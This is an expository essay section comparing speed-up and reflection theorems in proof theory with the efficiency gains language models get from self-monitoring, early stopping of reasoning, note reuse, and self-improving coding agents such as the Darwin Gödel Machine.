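To prove that two sums of the same n numbers in different orders are equal, a proof by basic steps has to rearrange the terms using the commutative and associative laws. A simple method takes about n² steps, and a careful one about n log n. With reflection, the prover can instead use a general theorem that two sums are equal if they have the same terms. But it still has to check that the terms are the same, and if it sorts them first, this also takes about n log n steps. The general theorem therefore saves at most a constant factor over the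 careful method.

Using an ordinary program to compare the two lists can save even more time, since it runs much faster than a prover can derive the result formally. The user then has to prove the program correct, which requires a formal account of the programming language. In the mid-1990s, many papers discussed this idea but few people used it. It has since become routine in some provers. The proof assistant Rocq, for example, proves many algebraic identities by having its kernel evaluate a verified procedure.

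These savings are nowhere near the gaps in Parikh's theorem, because a rearranged sum already has a short direct proof.

Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover based on reflection, for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. It can accept a formula as proved without producing a formal proof. As Moore explains in *Milawa*, Davis proved that whenever it does this, there is a proof that a trusted checker could check, "resource constraints aside". The trusted checker has also checked Davis's argument. The qualification about resources matters in principle because the proof could be far too long to write down, like the direct proof of Solovay's sentence Φ.

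The documentation for Milawa describes a chain of proof checkers. People have to trust the first one, A. They use A to verify B, B to verify C, and so on up to a full theorem prover. This prover found the proofs for the chain, which cover about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes, and wrote them in a form that A can check.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here, because A doesn't have to prove itself sound. It proves only that A could prove every formula B accepts, which leaves open whether those formulas are true. Myreen and Davis addressed that separately in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, using another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 2,000-line kernel follows the logic. By the second incompleteness theorem, Milawa could not have proved its own logic sound unless that logic was inconsistent. Any trusted prover could also have verified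 B, so the saving does not depend on Milawa doing it.

### Which assumptions a neural network meets

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with numerical weights learned in training. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

The theorems about proofs assume a fixed proof system, and many also assume that it is sound. A language model can output φ in one run and ¬φ in the next, or output φ and φ → ψ without ever outputting ψ. So nothing in the network works as a □ that satisfies the derivability conditions, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the model's confidence in its own answers. If the model writes proofs for Lean to check, the theorems apply to Lean's logic, not to the network.

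PA's provability predicate is defined using an exact description of PA's axioms and rules. A network also has an exact description, the file that contains its weights. But the network does not normally receive this file as input, and receiving it would not by itself enable the network to predict whether its next answer will be right. Experiments are needed to find out what a network can report about its own state.

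Blum's theorem allows exceptions on finitely many inputs, so it applies only when there are infinitely many. A model that reads at most a million tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10 to the power 5,000,000 possible inputs. That is too many to store in a lookup table, but it is still finite, so the exceptions could include every input the model will ever receive.

Finally, most of the theorems ignore constant factors, and some ignore polynomial ones. But constant factors matter to a company that runs a language model, since halving the number of tokens roughly halves the cost of generating them.

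Any gain a language model gets from monitoring itself is therefore at most analogous to the speed-up in a speed-up theorem. Experiments are needed to determine how large the gain is, whether it grows with the size of the problem, and whether an outside monitor would work as well.

### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of models that monitor and control their own thinking, concludes that doing so has tangible benefits on many kinds of task. The effect on speed is easiest to measure for early stopping. Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it or trying other approaches, so a monitor that detected the right answer could end the reasoning there.

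In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of reasoning into pieces, each ending in an intermediate answer. They trained a probe, a very small network, to predict from the model's hidden states (the numbers inside the model as it runs) whether each answer was correct. They stopped each chain at the first answer the probe scored above a threshold.

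They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model and MATH, a set of competition problems. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% right. With a threshold of 0.9, its accuracy was the same and it used 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% right. At a similar token count, the model got 87.4% right with the monitor and about 82.5% with a simple rule that stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers.

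Using 24% fewer tokens makes the model about 1.3 times as fast, if time is proportional to tokens. The probe is also less reliable on problems unlike those it was trained on. A probe trained on MATH ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 84% of the time on MATH, but only 63% of the time on logic puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the MATH-trained probe's probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME.

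Other methods need no trained probe. They interrupt the model, ask for a trial answer, and stop the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high probability or repeats it several times. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied both criteria to the full reasoning chains of five models on five benchmarks. The trial answer was wrong in 44% of the cases where its probability first became high enough to stop, and in 64% of those where the model had given the same answer three times in a row. On AIME, these error rates reached 69% and 83%.

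These rates do not measure how often the full chain would have ended in a correct answer. On hard mathematics, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.44 when stopping is based on confidence at a single step and 0.55 with full reasoning. Overconfidence may partly explain the gap. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), earlier work found that even the best reasoning models are overconfident, especially in wrong answers, and that this gets worse as the reasoning gets longer.

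The saving also seems to shrink as problems get harder. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence rises early and stays high in reasoning chains that reach a correct answer, while chains that reach a wrong answer run longer and keep fluctuating in confidence. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a network to predict the best stopping point, found a clear transition on easy problems but no sharp one on AIME or on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the theorems about provability and consistency, by contrast, the gain grows without limit as the sentences get larger.

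Deciding when to stop also takes computation. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on five models and counts the tokens each method uses for its checks. For programming problems, an answer averages about 600 tokens, so a method that asks for a complete trial answer at 20 points would use about 12,000 tokens on checking alone. The paper therefore leaves such methods out of its programming tests. Its token counts omit the work of storing and reloading the model's memory, so checking takes somewhat more computation than they indicate.

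Nguyen and colleagues also stopped reasoning chains at random points and drew eight answers at each. Accuracy sometimes fell as the reasoning went on, by more than their model of random variation predicted. This is a problem for methods that search for the shortest sufficient chain by repeatedly halving the interval, because they rely on the model staying able to answer correctly once it can. When forced to stop, some models went on reasoning in the space meant for the final answer, and some correct answers came with weaker supporting reasoning.

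Early stopping looks a little like the reflection rule, since both skip work once a shorter check has succeeded. But in a sound system, a proof of □φ guarantees φ. A prediction to which a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 is wrong about one time in ten even when the probe's probabilities are accurate, and on unfamiliar problems they are often inaccurate.

### Does the model have to be its own monitor?

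In the MATH experiment, an outside probe read the model's hidden states and stopped the chain. The model itself did not use the information in them. The probe and the model together form a self-monitoring system in the broad sense, but the result does not show whether a monitor needs access to the model's internal state.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the other model might be just as accurate.

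Other models are often as good as a model itself at predicting whether its answers will be correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models predict the correctness of their own answers and of other models' answers, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler advantage. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's hidden states, and others read those of a different model given the same question.

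On the full test sets, outside probes did about as well as probes of a model's own states in mathematics for all three models, and on factual questions for two of the three. One reason is that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics. An outside probe can therefore do well by predicting whether the model it reads will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. This would make sense if the models have learned different facts but the same mathematics is hard for all of them.

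These probes worked from the question, before the model had started to answer, whereas the early-stopping probe uses the model's state in the middle of a chain. A second model given the chain might do as well there too, but it would have to process the whole text, while the first model's hidden states are already available. So the practical advantage of using a model's own states may be that it takes less computation, even where the states contain no information that a second model couldn't get from the text.

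Studies disagree about how well models predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given their own measured history predicted their behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history. The gap may arise because Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading such data, but the models also did no better with their own history than with another model's.

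*Would this change your answer?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two small models that received the same training. It trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and the other model's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helps third parties predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. This held for every model family in the study, including one that does not write out its reasoning before answering. So some privileged access may exist, but better predictions do not by themselves make a model faster.

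### Reusing earlier reasoning

Models often re-derive the same fact in different problems. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model solve problems, review its own solutions and write short notes on steps that might be useful again. One note, for example, is a reminder to subtract the cases where both A and B happen when counting the cases where A or B happens. The notes go into a handbook, and the model receives relevant entries with each new problem.

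The model produced a handbook of 785 notes from 1,000 MATH problems. Using the handbook cut reasoning tokens by up to 46%, with accuracy at least as good as the same model's without it. A handbook for AIME gave similar results, but making it took many tokens. The model tried each of 60 old problems 16 times, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, or about 15.7 million tokens at most. The handbook reduces total token use only if it saves more tokens on new problems than it took to make.

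A model can also save tokens with notes that another model wrote, as Qwen3-32B did with this handbook. Didolkar and colleagues did not test Qwen3-32B with its own notes, so the experiment does not show whether a model's own notes help it more. They also trained other models on solutions written with the help of the notes. These models used fewer tokens and got more answers right than models trained on ordinary solutions.

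In another experiment, the model took notes on its attempts at a problem and then tried the same problem again. Its accuracy was up to 10% higher than when it revised an earlier attempt directly, but it used more tokens. The comparison is also biased towards the notes, because they drew on 16 earlier attempts and the revision drew on only one.

Unequal budgets like this can produce an apparent gain. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a system meant to collect lemmas and reuse them in later proofs. The study found no evidence that LEGO-Prover reused any lemma directly, and its advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared after accounting for the amount of computation. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that reuse was extremely rare in LEGO-Prover and a second system. The gains seemed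 to come mainly from the systems correcting their errors and taking the most common of several answers.

A handbook can't shorten proofs in the way that new axioms can. Suppose every note in it is a theorem, and the proofs of all the notes together have L symbols. Any proof that uses the notes becomes an ordinary proof if we put those L symbols in front of it, so the handbook saves at most L symbols on any proof, however long. The savings from adding Con(PA) as an axiom have no such limit, because PA has no proof of Con(PA). Notes can still help a model search, for example by suggesting what to try first, and this could save much more than L symbols of work. The theorems about proof length don't cover that kind of saving.

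### Networks that predict their own activity

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify images or film reviews while predicting the activity of some of their own units. A network can improve at the second task by predicting more accurately or by making its activity easier to predict. By two measures of complexity, the networks that predicted their own activity became simpler than the ones that didn't.

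Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on film reviews. The smallest networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction was weighted too heavily in training. The study did not measure speed, and it removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity, so the networks it compared had the same size and structure. It compared self-prediction only with ordinary training, so it does not show that self-prediction works better than the many other methods of making networks simpler, such as penalising large weights.

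In one robotics study, the gain does grow with the size of the problem. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that learn a model of their own movements with robots that learn a task directly. The more ways a robot could move, the more the self-model helped, and this correlation accounts for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.90). A self-model lets the robot try out movements in simulation, which takes fewer resources than trying them physically. But a trend across particular robots doesn't prove that the pattern holds for all larger ones, and an accurate simulator built by an engineer should help in the same way.

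### Rewriting code and testing the result

A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tests each change instead. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent looks at records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent still works, it gets a score on a set of programming tasks and joins an archive. The next change can start from any agent in the archive, including one that scored worse than its predecessor.

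After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software, compared with 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench) stayed the same, and all the improvement came from the code around it, such as better editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

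Choosing the highest scorer among dozens of agents can exaggerate the gain, because some will have scored well by luck. Tests on other tasks suggest that much of the gain is real. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. With a newer language model, the improved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%.

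The system relies on tests, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But good scores on past tasks do not guarantee that a change will help on new ones. The search is also slow, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared their full system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the rewriting never got better. That version's scores rose at first and then levelled off, and the full system did better. So it helps to improve the program that makes the improvements. This doesn't require an agent to edit its own code, though, since the best agent in the archive could rewrite the others. The comparison also doesn't establish whether the system has to rewrite itself, because it didn't include a strong outside agent that did all the rewriting from the start.

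The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot change everything about itself. People wrote the rules for choosing agents from the archive, and the system cannot edit them. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the procedure for writing the instructions for each change was fixed too. It presents a successor whose agents can modify how they propose and make improvements.

Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The theorem does not cover the actual system, which can only estimate the value from the descendants it has produced so far. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) accordingly describes the measure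 as an approximation to the Gödel machine ideal.

Self-modification also doesn't let these systems solve problems that no fixed program could. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the language model, the tests and other resources are fixed and available to a program, one unchanging program with the same resources can simulate the whole process, including every change to the code. Any advantage of self-modification must therefore come from using less computation or finding a good program sooner.

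It is an open question whether longer runs would keep producing better agents. Even if they did, the progress would be only analogous to Blum's endless speed-up, because a benchmark has finitely many tasks, its score cannot exceed 100%, and nothing guarantees that the next change will be an improvement.
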